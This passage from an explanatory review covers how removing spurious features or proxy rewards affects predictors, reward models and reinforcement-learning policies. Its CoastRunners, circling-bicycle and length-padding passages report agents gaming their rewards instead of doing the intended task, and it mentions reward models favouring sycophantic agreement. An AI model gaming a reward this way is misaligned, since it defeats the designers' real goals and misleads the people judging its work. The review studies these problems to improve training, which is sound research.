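| Without the feature | 92.1 | 82.5 | 89.0 |
| With the feature, at its least favourable value | 47.3 | 66.7 | 74.9 |
| Without the feature, after self-training | 92.7 | 83.2 | 89.6 |

The losses of 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points are small but well above the run-to-run variation of about 0.1 points. In Double-MNIST, the gap shrank as Khani and Liang added training examples, as expected if scarce data caused it. The comments are a less clean test for two reasons. Some remarks are toxic when they mention one group but not another, so the identity term carried real information. Some labels were also biased. For example, raters had marked the comment "username is gay" as toxic, and a model without access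 to the word "gay" will score worse for disagreeing with them.

The third row of the table shows the benefit of removing the spurious feature. For each test example, Khani and Liang set the feature to whichever value was worst for the model. On Double-MNIST, the accuracy of the model with the feature fell to 47.3%, while a model without it is unaffected. They also prove, for their linear setting, that the worst-case error without the feature is never greater than with it.

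The averages hide large and opposite changes within CelebA.

| Group | Share of people, % | Accuracy with earrings, % | Accuracy without, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 |

The earrings variable improved predictions for people who fitted the correlation and made them worse for those who did not. Whether removing it harmed the true goal depends on what that goal is. Removal lowered overall accuracy by one point, which is a loss if the designers want the most correct answers for a population like this one, but it raised the unweighted average across the four groups from 73.3% to 77.6%, which is a gain if they care about the groups equally. In the toxicity task, the largest difference in accuracy between identity terms on non-toxic comments fell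 from 20.5 to 1.8 points. But accuracy on toxic comments that mention "gay" fell by 40 points, so a moderator would miss far more abuse of that kind.

### Reliance on another feature can grow

Removing one spurious feature can increase the weight on another. Khani and Liang give an example with two spurious features, s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃, a target of 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and again the single training example (1, 0, 0). Both spurious features equal 1 there, so the minimum-norm rule splits the total weight of 2 equally among z₁, s₁ and s₂, giving each 2/3. After s₂ is removed, only z₁ and s₁ share the total, and the weight on s₁ rises to 1. The implied weight on z₂ goes from −2 to −3, further from the correct value of 2, while the implied weight on z₃ improves from −2 to 0. The weight on s₁ rises because the two spurious features agree in the training data, so either can substitute for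 the other.

The effect was modest in CelebA. Khani and Liang compared a model that used hair colour and earrings with one that used only earrings. Removing hair colour lowered accuracy under the least favourable earrings value from 68.5% to 66.7%, and accuracy for people with earrings only fell from 37.0% to 33.3%.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) looked for such a shift in a policy. They trained a three-billion-parameter language model on the scores of an eight-billion-parameter reward model, minus a penalty for long answers. As the penalty rose, answers became shorter, but the model's average expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. That confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right, and accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training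 without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to optimisation shifting from length to confidence, since leaving out qualifications shortens an answer and reward models tend to favour confident answers. But they set the size of the penalty by hand instead of matching it to how much the reward model relied on length. The penalty may therefore have overcorrected for the bias, and the pressure to be brief may have directly caused part of the loss in accuracy.

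They also prove that developers cannot detect such a shift by testing the edited reward model on a fixed set of answers. In their construction, the same edit gets identical benchmark results with four different starting policies. After training, one policy improves without this shift, another improves but relies more on a second spurious feature, a third relies more on that feature without improving, and the fourth gets worse without any shift. To tell these outcomes apart, developers have to train a policy on the edited reward, or use that reward to select among a policy's answers, and then measure correctness along with several spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found none that reported all of this.

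### Edits to larger reward models

Recent work on reward models with up to eight billion parameters mostly finds small losses or gains from removing a feature. These studies edit a reward model after training, whereas Khani and Liang train a new model without the feature. The studies therefore measure the effect of removal in larger models but do not directly test the explanation based on scarce data.

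In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) find the direction in a reward model's internal activity that best separates two kinds of answer, such as hesitant and direct ones, and subtract the activity along it. Removing the directions for length, answer position and expressed uncertainty together lowered five reward models' average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The losses in Khani and Liang's experiments were about the same size.

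The effects again varied in ways the average doesn't show. Fein and colleagues also removed the directions for stated confidence ("low", "medium" or "high") and measured the correlation between the confidence level the reward model preferred and whether it had picked the right answer. In one model the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39. In another it fell from 0.35 to 0.13, but stayed at 0.35 when they removed only half of the activity along those directions. The response to stated confidence was apparently mostly bias in the first model but partly informative in the second. Sycophancy was even harder to separate from justified agreement. No setting of the edit reduced the reward for agreeing with users' mistakes without also reducing the reward for agreeing when they were right, or causing some other harm.

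*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) limits the damage in advance by choosing, for each attribute, the edit that changes the scores most while keeping the loss of accuracy on held-out preferences within a fixed limit. Combining several edits raised accuracy on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, averaged over five reward models. These benchmarks concentrate on cases where surface features mislead, so the gains resemble the one for celebrities with earrings only and would be smaller on an ordinary mixture of answers. Policies trained on an edited reward model became less wordy and less sycophantic, and an independent language model judged their answers to be of comparable quality.

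The gain from removal also depends on how strong the correlation was. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compared removal methods on test data that reversed the correlation, which should favour these methods. On an artificial digit dataset, the methods brought no substantial gain until the spurious feature accompanied the target in more than 85% of the relevant training cases. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a similar threshold for policies. Language models trained by reinforcement learning learned to use a search tool on mathematics problems in response to an irrelevant cue in the prompt, mainly when the cue matched tool use in at least 80% of the training examples. Adding a reward for using the tool only when necessary nearly eliminated this behaviour, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

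### Recovering the loss with unlabelled data

Khani and Liang's remedy for scarce data is *self-training*. They first train a model with the spurious feature on the labelled examples and use it to label many unlabelled ones. They then train a second model on both sets without the spurious feature. In the tutoring example, the first model would use lesson time to rate many unrated lessons that contain practice. From these ratings, the second model would learn to give practice a weight of α without using lesson time.

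In the linear setting, with enough varied unlabelled examples, the second model makes exactly the same predictions as the first, so it makes the same errors when α is below 0 or above 4. Changing the recorded lesson time no longer affects the score, but the model's weight on practice still comes from lesson time. Designers who object to the influence of lesson time therefore haven't fully eliminated it by removing the feature.

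On real data, self-training did better for the disadvantaged groups than this theory predicts. In CelebA, its accuracy for people with earrings only was 58.7%, almost as high as without the feature and far above the original 33.3%. Overall, self-training recovered all of the lost accuracy on Double-MNIST, 0.7 of the 1.0 points lost on CelebA and 0.6 of the 1.1 points lost on toxic comments. The smaller recovery on toxic comments fits the other causes of loss in that dataset, since more examples cannot replace the information an identity term gave about a comment.

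Developers of reward models can also create the missing variety. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of answers that differ in one real quality, and pairs that differ only in irrelevant respects and count as ties. This raised average accuracy on RewardBench, an earlier version of the same test, by up to 5.4%. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a training signal that measures how well one can reconstruct a question's intent from the answer. With it, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. Both methods give training a better basis for choosing among rules that fit the data, without deleting a feature.

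## Removing intermediate rewards from reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a policy learns from the rewards it receives for its own attempts, so removing a reward can change which examples it learns from, whereas removing a feature from a predictor leaves the developers' examples the same. For instance, a tutoring policy that is no longer rewarded for getting a pupil halfway may stop getting pupils halfway, and then it never receives the reward for finishing.

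A reward is *sparse* if most attempts earn nothing, such as when the tutor gets credit only for pupils who pass a final exam. *Intermediate rewards* give credit for progress along the way, for example for each topic a pupil completes. They are proxies because progress usually, but not always, leads to the final result.

### Ten choices in a row

Suppose a lesson has ten steps, and at each step the tutor either gives a hint or sets a new problem, only one of which is right. The pupil masters the topic only if the tutor chooses correctly at all ten steps. The tutor earns a reward of 1 if the pupil masters the topic and 0 otherwise. Each lesson is an *episode*, or one complete attempt.

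An untrained tutor chooses at random and succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 episodes on average. The chance of at least one success in 500 episodes is 1 − (1023/1024)⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. In the other 61% of 500-episode training runs, every episode gets a reward of 0, and the tutor learns nothing because an episode with nine right choices gets the same reward as an episode with none.

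If the tutor also receives an immediate reward of 1 for every right choice, it can find all ten in two episodes by giving only hints in one and setting only problems in the other.

The intermediate reward matters much less to a tutor that is already fairly good.

| Chance of a right choice at each step | Successful episodes | Chance of any success in 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 1,024 | 39% |
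| 60% | 1 in 165 | 95% |
| 70% | 1 in 35 | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 1 in 3 | over 99.9% |

If the tutor makes each of the ten choices in a lesson correctly 50% of the time, getting one particular choice right raises the chance of success by only 0.2 percentage points, because the other nine will probably include a mistake. At 90%, it raises the chance by 39 points. Removing the intermediate reward at that stage leaves the tutor with a usable signal, although a single wrong choice still makes the whole lesson count as a failure.

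### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

One form of reward shaping provably leaves the best policy as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give each situation s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which can express how promising the situation is. When an action leads from s to s′, the learner receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

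Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number up to 1 by which rewards lose value with each step of delay. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start),

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the designers set the potential at the end to 0, only −Φ(start) remains. No action can affect that, so the term changes the total of every policy by the same amount. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal too.

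In the ten-step lesson, let Φ be the number of right choices so far, and let γ be 1. The tutor gets a reward of 1 for each right choice among the first nine, and the sum of these rewards is subtracted at the end. A lesson with one mistake then gets 0 in total, as it did without shaping. The early rewards still help a method such as *Q-learning*, which updates its estimate of an action's value after every step. They do not help a method that evaluates each choice only by the sum of all rewards up to the end of the lesson, because the subtraction cancels them.

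Removing a potential-based term therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged but can worsen the policy that training finds. Ng, Harada and Russell report that good potentials substantially reduce learning time, so the loss can be large. An ideal potential would equal the total reward that the best policy can still earn from each situation, and the learner would then need to look only one step ahead.

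Designers who distrust an intermediate reward can convert it to a potential-based form instead of deleting it. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares potential-based and ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms sped up learning only marginally more than the ordinary ones, but they were much less sensitive to how heavily the designers weighted them.

### Shaping that changes the best policy

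Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal, unless the designers know something more about the environment. Klassen illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching a goal. Suppose the designers add 3 points for each move towards the goal. The bicycle then earns 2 points for a move forward and loses 1 for a move back, so it gains a point each time it goes forward and back. With no discounting or time limit, it can earn more by doing this forever than by reaching the goal. If the added reward came from a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, the bicycle would also lose 3 extra points for the move back, and each round trip would leave it 2 points worse off.

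Klassen recounts that Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 with a more realistic simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Removing the bonus would have made reaching the goal the best policy again, but the bicycle would have had to find the goal without guidance.

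A better-known case is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent that, instead of finishing the race, circled in a lagoon and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It scored about 20% higher than human players, according to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025). The agent's reward was the game's own score, which OpenAI's researchers had assumed would reflect success in the race. DeepMind (2020) calls the points for targets a shaping reward that changed the best policy, but the researchers had not added them to a reward for finishing. Removing the points would therefore have left the agent with no reward until someone supplied one for finishing.

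### Why a limited agent may need a different reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that a reward that changes the best policy can also be exactly what an agent needs. They distinguish *fitness*, the measure by which designers judge an agent, from the reward the agent learns from. For a given agent and range of environments, the *optimal reward* is the one that leads to the highest average fitness when the agent learns from it. This definition doesn't require the optimal reward to equal fitness.

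In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by 1 for every step it is not hungry. Water adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst, and let agents learn by Q-learning for 75,000 steps. The best function gave a hungry agent −0.05 if it was also thirsty and −0.01 if it was not. Every function that beat the best reward based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst.

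An agent with unlimited time could learn the value of drinking from the food reward alone. The thirst penalty improves fitness because it helps the agent learn this sooner. But only penalties in a narrow range around 0.04 did well. Some reward functions favored not being thirsty so strongly that the agent kept drinking and ate too little. Removing the thirst term from one of those could have raised fitness.

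The forgetful bird almost stopped finding worms when it lost its reward for varied behaviour, and more time would not have fixed its limitation. Sorg and colleagues gave another simulated bird a different limitation. Two adjacent squares in the middle of its grid form a dark room, and the bird cannot tell them apart. When it learns from worms alone, it repeatedly enters the room and leaves by the side it came in, because its model of the world predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side.

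Sorg and colleagues added a penalty for places where the bird's predictions had recently been wrong and a small reward for actions it had seldom tried. The bird then took the longer way round. In a second environment, a fan blows the bird away from the worm, and the bird's model cannot represent how the wind relates to the worm's position. A bird rewarded only for worms tries to push past the fan.

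| Worms eaten per step | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Reward for worms only | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Mixed reward tuned for the dark room | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Mixed reward tuned for the fan | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Best agent that avoids the difficult squares | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

Without the two extra terms, the bird gets 85% fewer worms in the dark room and 58% fewer with the fan. Tuning the reward to one environment doesn't fully explain these losses, because each mixed reward worked nearly as well in the other environment. But the two environments have much in common, and in both the bird does best when it avoids the squares that its model gets wrong.

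Sorg and colleagues also tested a standard problem in which a two-part mechanical arm must swing its tip above a line. The usual reward deducts a point for every time step. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every level of detail in the agent's representation except the coarsest, and often helped more than refining the representation did.

Improved systems may still benefit from such rewards, even if Sorg and colleagues are right that the benefit disappears once an agent has no limits. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* notes that all practical agents are limited in computing power, representation or data, and larger systems are usually given harder tasks. The effect of removing a reward therefore depends on how limited the system is at the task in question.

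### Dota 2 with wins and losses only

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a computer game between two teams of five heroes. The system makes about 20,000 decisions in a game, which lasts about 45 minutes. The designers wanted it to win, but they also rewarded it for collecting gold, gaining experience and destroying enemy buildings, among other things. A win earned each hero 5 points, while destroying one of the enemy's barracks earned 6.

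The designers modelled these rewards loosely on potential-based shaping, but its guarantee did not apply. For instance, heroes kept the reward for gold after spending or losing the gold. The terms also depended on each other. A hero that kills one of the game's minor creatures collects gold and experience, and the designers deducted 0.16 points for each kill because the rewards for both were so high. Deleting the gold and experience terms but keeping the deduction would have trained the heroes to avoid a main source of gold.

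Berner and colleagues also ran a small experiment without intermediate rewards. The policy reached a rating of 155 on TrueSkill, a scale on which random play scored 0 and a hand-written program that could beat beginners scored about 100. They were surprised it did so well, but training needed much more play than with the intermediate rewards. The resulting policy was weaker at the start of games and had learned to coordinate fights near the end. One would expect a policy rewarded only for winning to learn most near the end, where fewer later decisions obscure the effect of each action.

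The version that beat the world champions had a rating of 254, but the gap of 99 points does not measure the loss from removing the intermediate rewards, because that version trained for ten months on far more hardware. The small experiment had its own baseline with intermediate rewards, but the baseline discounted rewards over a horizon of 180 seconds, while the run without them used an hour. With the shorter horizon, a win 45 minutes away would count for less than a millionth of an immediate one. With the longer horizon it counts for almost half, but the training signal then includes the effects of thousands of later decisions. Some of the extra training may therefore be due to the longer horizon, although removing the intermediate rewards made that horizon necessary.

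### Step rewards and final-answer rewards in reasoning models

Developers face a similar choice when they train language models to reason in writing before they answer. An *outcome reward* depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A *process reward* adds up scores for individual reasoning steps, much as overseer approval scores individual actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, says that outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever a program can check the answer, but don't show which step caused a failure. Process rewards provide that information but are harder to collect. They usually come from a trained model, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased and that policies can exploit them.

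Many developers have chosen not to score intermediate steps. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey, reports that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by checking only final answers, and lists low cost and reliability as the main advantages of this approach. The model's success shows that step rewards are not always necessary, but not whether the same model would have done better with them.

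*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) makes that comparison for a small language model, using the 1,319 test questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

| Weight on steps | Weight on the final answer | Correct final answers, % |
|---|---|---|
| No training | No training | 33.13 |
| 100% | 0% | 63.73 |
| 90% | 10% | 61.10 |
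| 50% | 50% | 57.40 |
| 10% | 90% | 49.30 |
| 0% | 100% | 53.75 |

Removing the step rewards from the equal mixture lowered the score by 3.7 percentage points. The drop more likely came from the difficulty of telling which steps in a wrong solution were at fault than from a sparse final-answer reward, since the untrained model already solved a third of the problems. The paper suggests that detailed signals are especially useful to small models.

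The model did best when it received no reward for the final answer, even though the test measured final answers. Under Singh and colleagues' argument, this can happen when the learner is limited.

When step rewards made up only 10% of the total reward, accuracy was 4.5 points higher without them. Each percentage in the table has a standard error of about 1.4 points from the limited number of questions, so the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain the gap. But training runs with the same settings also differ from one another, and there is no clear reason why a small weight on steps should hurt when larger weights help. The result is weak evidence that removing step rewards can help, and it comes from one small model on fairly easy problems.

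The effect of removing step rewards should also depend on their form. If every acceptable step earns a positive score, a solution with many unnecessary steps can earn more than a short one, just as the bicycle earned points by going forward and back. Removing such a reward could improve the optimal policy. Developers could also avoid this incentive by rewarding each step by the change in the estimated chance of a correct final answer, with the estimate set to zero once the model has answered. This would be potential-based shaping, so errors in the estimate could slow learning but not change the optimal policy.

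The percentage of correct answers is also a proxy if developers want sound reasoning. A model can reach the correct answer through two mistakes that cancel out, and an outcome reward would still give it full credit. Developers would have to check the steps as well as the answers to find out whether removing the step rewards harmed the reasoning.

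## Removing answer length from the reward of language models

Chatbot developers usually first train a reward model on labelled pairs of answers. They then train the language model, now called the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

A longer answer often contains more information, which is a good reason to prefer it. But people and automatic judges also tend to prefer the longer of two answers with the same content, according to studies cited in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026). Preference labels do not record why an answer was preferred, so a reward model can learn to score longer answers higher in both cases.

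Improvements in quality and increases in length are hard to separate even in a single answer. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model is asked which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before training on the reward, the model answered "paper cups and plastic cups". After training, it correctly chose iron and aluminium nails, but added a long explanation that was unnecessary and partly wrong.

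### A reward for nothing but length

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of this training comes from length. They used language models with seven billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards, and three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human ratings of answers to open-ended questions. Stack contains answers to technical questions, ranked by users' upvotes. RLCD contains conversations in which a language model wrote one reply when told to be helpful and another when told to be unhelpful. Always choosing the longer answer would match the label in 55.7% of pairs on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD.

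Ordinary training made answers longer on all three datasets. To see whether the reward had risen for reasons other than length, Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training. In this comparison, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|.

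The reward is highest when the answer has the target length L, and falls as the answer gets longer or shorter. A set of OpenAI models judged the results, using prompts designed to make them imitate human raters. The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting model, so 50% means no improvement. Lengths are in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
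| Starting model: length | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Learned reward: length | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Learned reward: win rate, % | 58 | 58 | 63 |
| Length-only reward: length | 118 | 252 | 98 |
| Length-only reward: win rate, % | 56 | 59 | 64 |
| Longest of eight starting answers: length | 141 | 249 | 117 |
| Longest of eight starting answers: win rate, % | 48 | 57 | 52 |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one, so the reward models contributed little beyond length that this judge could detect. But the results suggest that length was a useful training signal. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length wrote only 18 tokens more than the starting model and won 56% of comparisons. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model added 41 tokens but won only 48%, so the judge did not simply prefer longer answers.

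Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model explains the difference. Repetitive padding would incur a large penalty, so the policy has to reach the target length by describing more. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

### Taking length out of the preferences

Singhal and colleagues tried three ways to make the reward model depend less on length. *Balancing* discards pairs until, at every length difference, the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one. *Augmentation* adds 25% more pairs, each containing an answer to the question and an answer to a different question, with the relevant one labeled as better. Length does little to predict the label in these pairs. The third method trains only on the half of the data about which an earlier reward model was least confident.

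The table shows how often each reward model picked the preferred answer, where guessing would give 50%. The number in brackets is the correlation between the model's scores and answer length.

| Reward model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5% (0.72) | 70.0% (0.55) | 80.0% (0.67) |
| Balanced data | 52.6% (−0.13) | 61.9% (−0.09) | 73.1% (0.62) |
| Low-confidence half | 58.8% (0.67) | 59.5% (0.31) | 77.2% (0.57) |
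| Augmented data | 62.5% (0.35) | 72.6% (0.37) | 80.0% (0.43) |

Balancing removed the correlation on WebGPT and Stack, but left the WebGPT reward model only slightly more accurate than guessing. Part of the lost accuracy comes from the test itself, because longer answers won more often in these datasets and a reward model that ignores length can't use it to predict the winner. But on WebGPT, length alone predicts the winner only 5.7 points better than guessing, and balancing lowered accuracy by 8.9 points. Balancing also leaves fewer pairs to learn from, which can reduce accuracy by itself, as with the small datasets in the section on predictors.

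Singhal and colleagues also tracked how the reward model's scores for each training pair changed during training. For most pairs, it gave the two answers nearly equal scores. Where it was confident, it mostly favoured the longer answer, even when that was wrong. Apart from length, it had apparently learned little from WebGPT that it could use to rank answers. Augmentation avoided the loss by training the reward model to favour answers that were relevant to the question.

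A less accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a worse policy, so Singhal and colleagues also trained policies on these reward models. In addition, they tried changes to the second stage of training. One was a length penalty that adds (1 − length/N) standard deviations to the reward, where N is roughly the starting model's average answer length, so an answer of length 2N loses one standard deviation. Another change left long answers out of training, and a third pulled the policy more strongly towards the starting model.

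The win rates below are against the policy with standard training, so 50% means the change made no difference. A dash means the run gave no usable result, generally because the reward did not rise during training.

| Win rate, % | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42 | 42 | 37 |
| Balanced data | – | 57 | 44 |
| Augmented data | 49 | 58 | 44 |
| Low-confidence half | 44 | 44 | 50 |
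| Length penalty | – | – | 44 |
| Long answers left out | 48 | – | – |
| Stronger pull to the starting model | 45 | 45 | 43 |

The length penalty worked on only one dataset, and there it reduced the improvement over the starting model by almost half. One would expect the failures on the other datasets if the reward rose mainly with length, because the penalty would cancel that increase and leave the policy little else to improve.

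Balancing had the opposite effect on Stack. It lowered the reward model's accuracy by eight points, but the policy beat the standard one with answers of 148 tokens instead of 257. This may be because the researchers capped answers at about 256 tokens, which must often have cut off the standard policy's answers. The cap can't be the whole explanation, because the policy with augmented data did equally well with answers of 256 tokens.

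### Whether quality fell or only the score

The automatic judge in these experiments has a length bias of its own, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. The win rate, which serves as the task score, therefore depends on the proxy. A policy that learns to be brief may lose comparisons without giving worse answers.

This makes the small losses on WebGPT unconvincing. With augmented data, the policy's answers were 40% shorter and still won 49% of comparisons against the standard policy. If the judge favoured length at all, the shorter answers were probably at least as good. The length penalty's result on RLCD is harder to interpret. Answers became about a quarter shorter and won 44% of comparisons, which could reflect either missing content or the judge's preference for longer answers.

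*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to correct for a bias toward longer answers. AlpacaEval is a test with 805 instructions, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. The baseline was also GPT-4 Turbo, so it scores 50% by definition. When the researchers asked the baseline model to be as concise as possible, its score fell to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%.

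The correction starts with a statistical model of the judge's decisions. It expresses the log-odds of a win, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of three terms:

log-odds = model term + length term + instruction term.

The model term describes how good the model is relative to the baseline, and the instruction term how well it does on this particular instruction. The length term is

φ × tanh(d/s),

where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the judge's sensitivity to length for this model. The function tanh levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. After estimating the terms, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and calculate the win rate that the other two imply. For example, if the log-odds are 0.4, the win rate is 60%. If 0.6 of that came from length, the remainder is −0.2, and the *length-controlled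 win rate* is 45%.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% when it was asked for brief or detailed answers. The ranking of models also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for a real difference is modest (p = 0.07). Since people also like long answers, the better agreement suggests that GPT-4 Turbo, as a judge, favored them more than people did.

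If a model writes more when it has more to say, the length term absorbs part of the credit for the extra content, and the correction removes it. GPT-4 Turbo's lower score when asked to be concise may also be a real loss, because its short answers may have left out something useful. Changing the prompt can still affect the corrected score. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the requested length. A small change in this measure is therefore weak evidence about quality, and tests with definite right answers are a useful second check.

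### Giving length its own output

Later methods try to remove length from the reward while keeping all the preference data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, give the reward model two outputs, or heads: one for quality, Q, and one for length, L. Training pursues two aims at once:

- The sum Q + L should predict which answer people prefer, as the single score does in a standard reward model.
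- Q should have no correlation with the answer's length, and L should have as high a correlation with it as possible.

After training the reward model, the developers discard L and train the policy on Q alone. L matters in the reward model because the preferences in the data depend partly on length, and L accounts for that part so that Q does not have to.

Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and plotted a language-model judge's score against average length. They compared the best scores at each length so that a policy couldn't gain merely by writing more. Policies trained on Q did better than those trained on an ordinary reward, with or without a length penalty.

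Other groups have had less success with the method. Kim and colleagues rebuilt it with a three-billion-parameter model and trained a policy on the resulting reward. The policy's answers became half as long, but its length-controlled win rate was 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for a policy trained on a reward model with the usual length bias and 17.0% for the starting model. The policy therefore did worse than it had before reward training, even on a measure designed not to penalize short answers. The rebuilt version may have been poorly tuned, since the researchers were testing it as a competitor to their own method. Still, a reward that is uncorrelated with length can also be only weakly related to quality.

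### Subtracting the average reward for each length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of a finished reward model without retraining it. They assume that each score is the sum of the answer's real quality and a bonus that depends only on length. They estimate the bonus as the average score of answers with similar lengths, then subtract this estimate from the score. Their preferred version replaces the plain average with a line fitted through the nearby scores, with more weight on the closest lengths.

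Suppose a 300-word answer scores 5.0 and a 100-word answer to the same question scores 4.0. Answers of about 300 words score 4.5 on average, and those of about 100 words score 3.0. Subtracting the average score for each length leaves the long answer with 0.5 and the short one with 1.0, so the short answer now has the higher reward.

This is correct only if long answers are no better than short ones on average. If 1.0 of the 1.5-point difference between the averages reflects better content, only 0.5 is bias, and the long answer should win by 0.5. Huang and colleagues therefore also offer a version that subtracts only a chosen fraction of the estimate. This is like keeping the gameable measure at a lower weight when choosing among the ten lesson plans, and the designers again need some idea of how much of the correlation is real.

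On RewardBench, the best version of the correction raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.1 points, and no model lost more than about one point. Huang and colleagues then tested whether the correction also led to better policies. They had a language model write five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, scored the answers with a reward model, and trained the language model to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. They did this with two language models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and two reward models.

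| | Llama, reward model 1 | Llama, reward model 2 | Gemma, reward model 1 | Gemma, reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length-controlled win rate, %** | | | | |
| Before this training | 23.9 | 23.9 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| Original reward | 41.8 | 41.0 | 62.8 | 63.2 |
| Length penalty | 50.0 | 48.4 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| Corrected reward | 51.4 | 50.5 | 69.5 | 70.5 |
| **Average on eight benchmarks** | | | | |
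| Before this training | 62.7 | 62.7 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| Original reward | 60.5 | 60.9 | 58.9 | 55.3 |
| Length penalty | 61.8 | 62.1 | 60.5 | 57.3 |
| Corrected reward | 61.9 | 61.8 | 60.8 | 58.3 |

The benchmarks include school mathematics and general knowledge, where a judge's preference for long answers should matter little. Training on the original reward lowered these results, and removing the length bias recovered about a third to two thirds of the drop. This recovery is stronger evidence that the removal improved more than the score than the win rates are. It doesn't show that the answers became more helpful to users, because these benchmarks don't measure helpfulness.

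A simple penalty of 0.001 points per character did nearly as well here. In another test, in which reward models ranked 184 language models, the same penalty had no effect with one reward model and made another's ranking worse. Reward models use different scales, so a penalty that is right for one may be far too large or too small for another.

### Fitting the shape of the bias

A constant penalty per word also suits only a bias that grows steadily with length. In the reward model studied in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025), the score rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell slightly. A constant penalty that fits the short answers would therefore penalize the long ones too much.

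First, they train an ordinary reward model, which is biased by length. They then train a small network to predict the reward model's scores from answer length alone, which gives a curve of reward against length. Finally, they continue training the reward model on the preferences while penalising any correlation between its scores and the curve. During this step they alternate between training the two networks, so that the curve still fits the reward model as it changes.

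The accuracy of the reward model changed little overall, but a great deal within groups, as with the celebrities and their earrings.

| Accuracy, % | All pairs | Preferred answer is longer | Preferred answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, standard | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bias removed | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |
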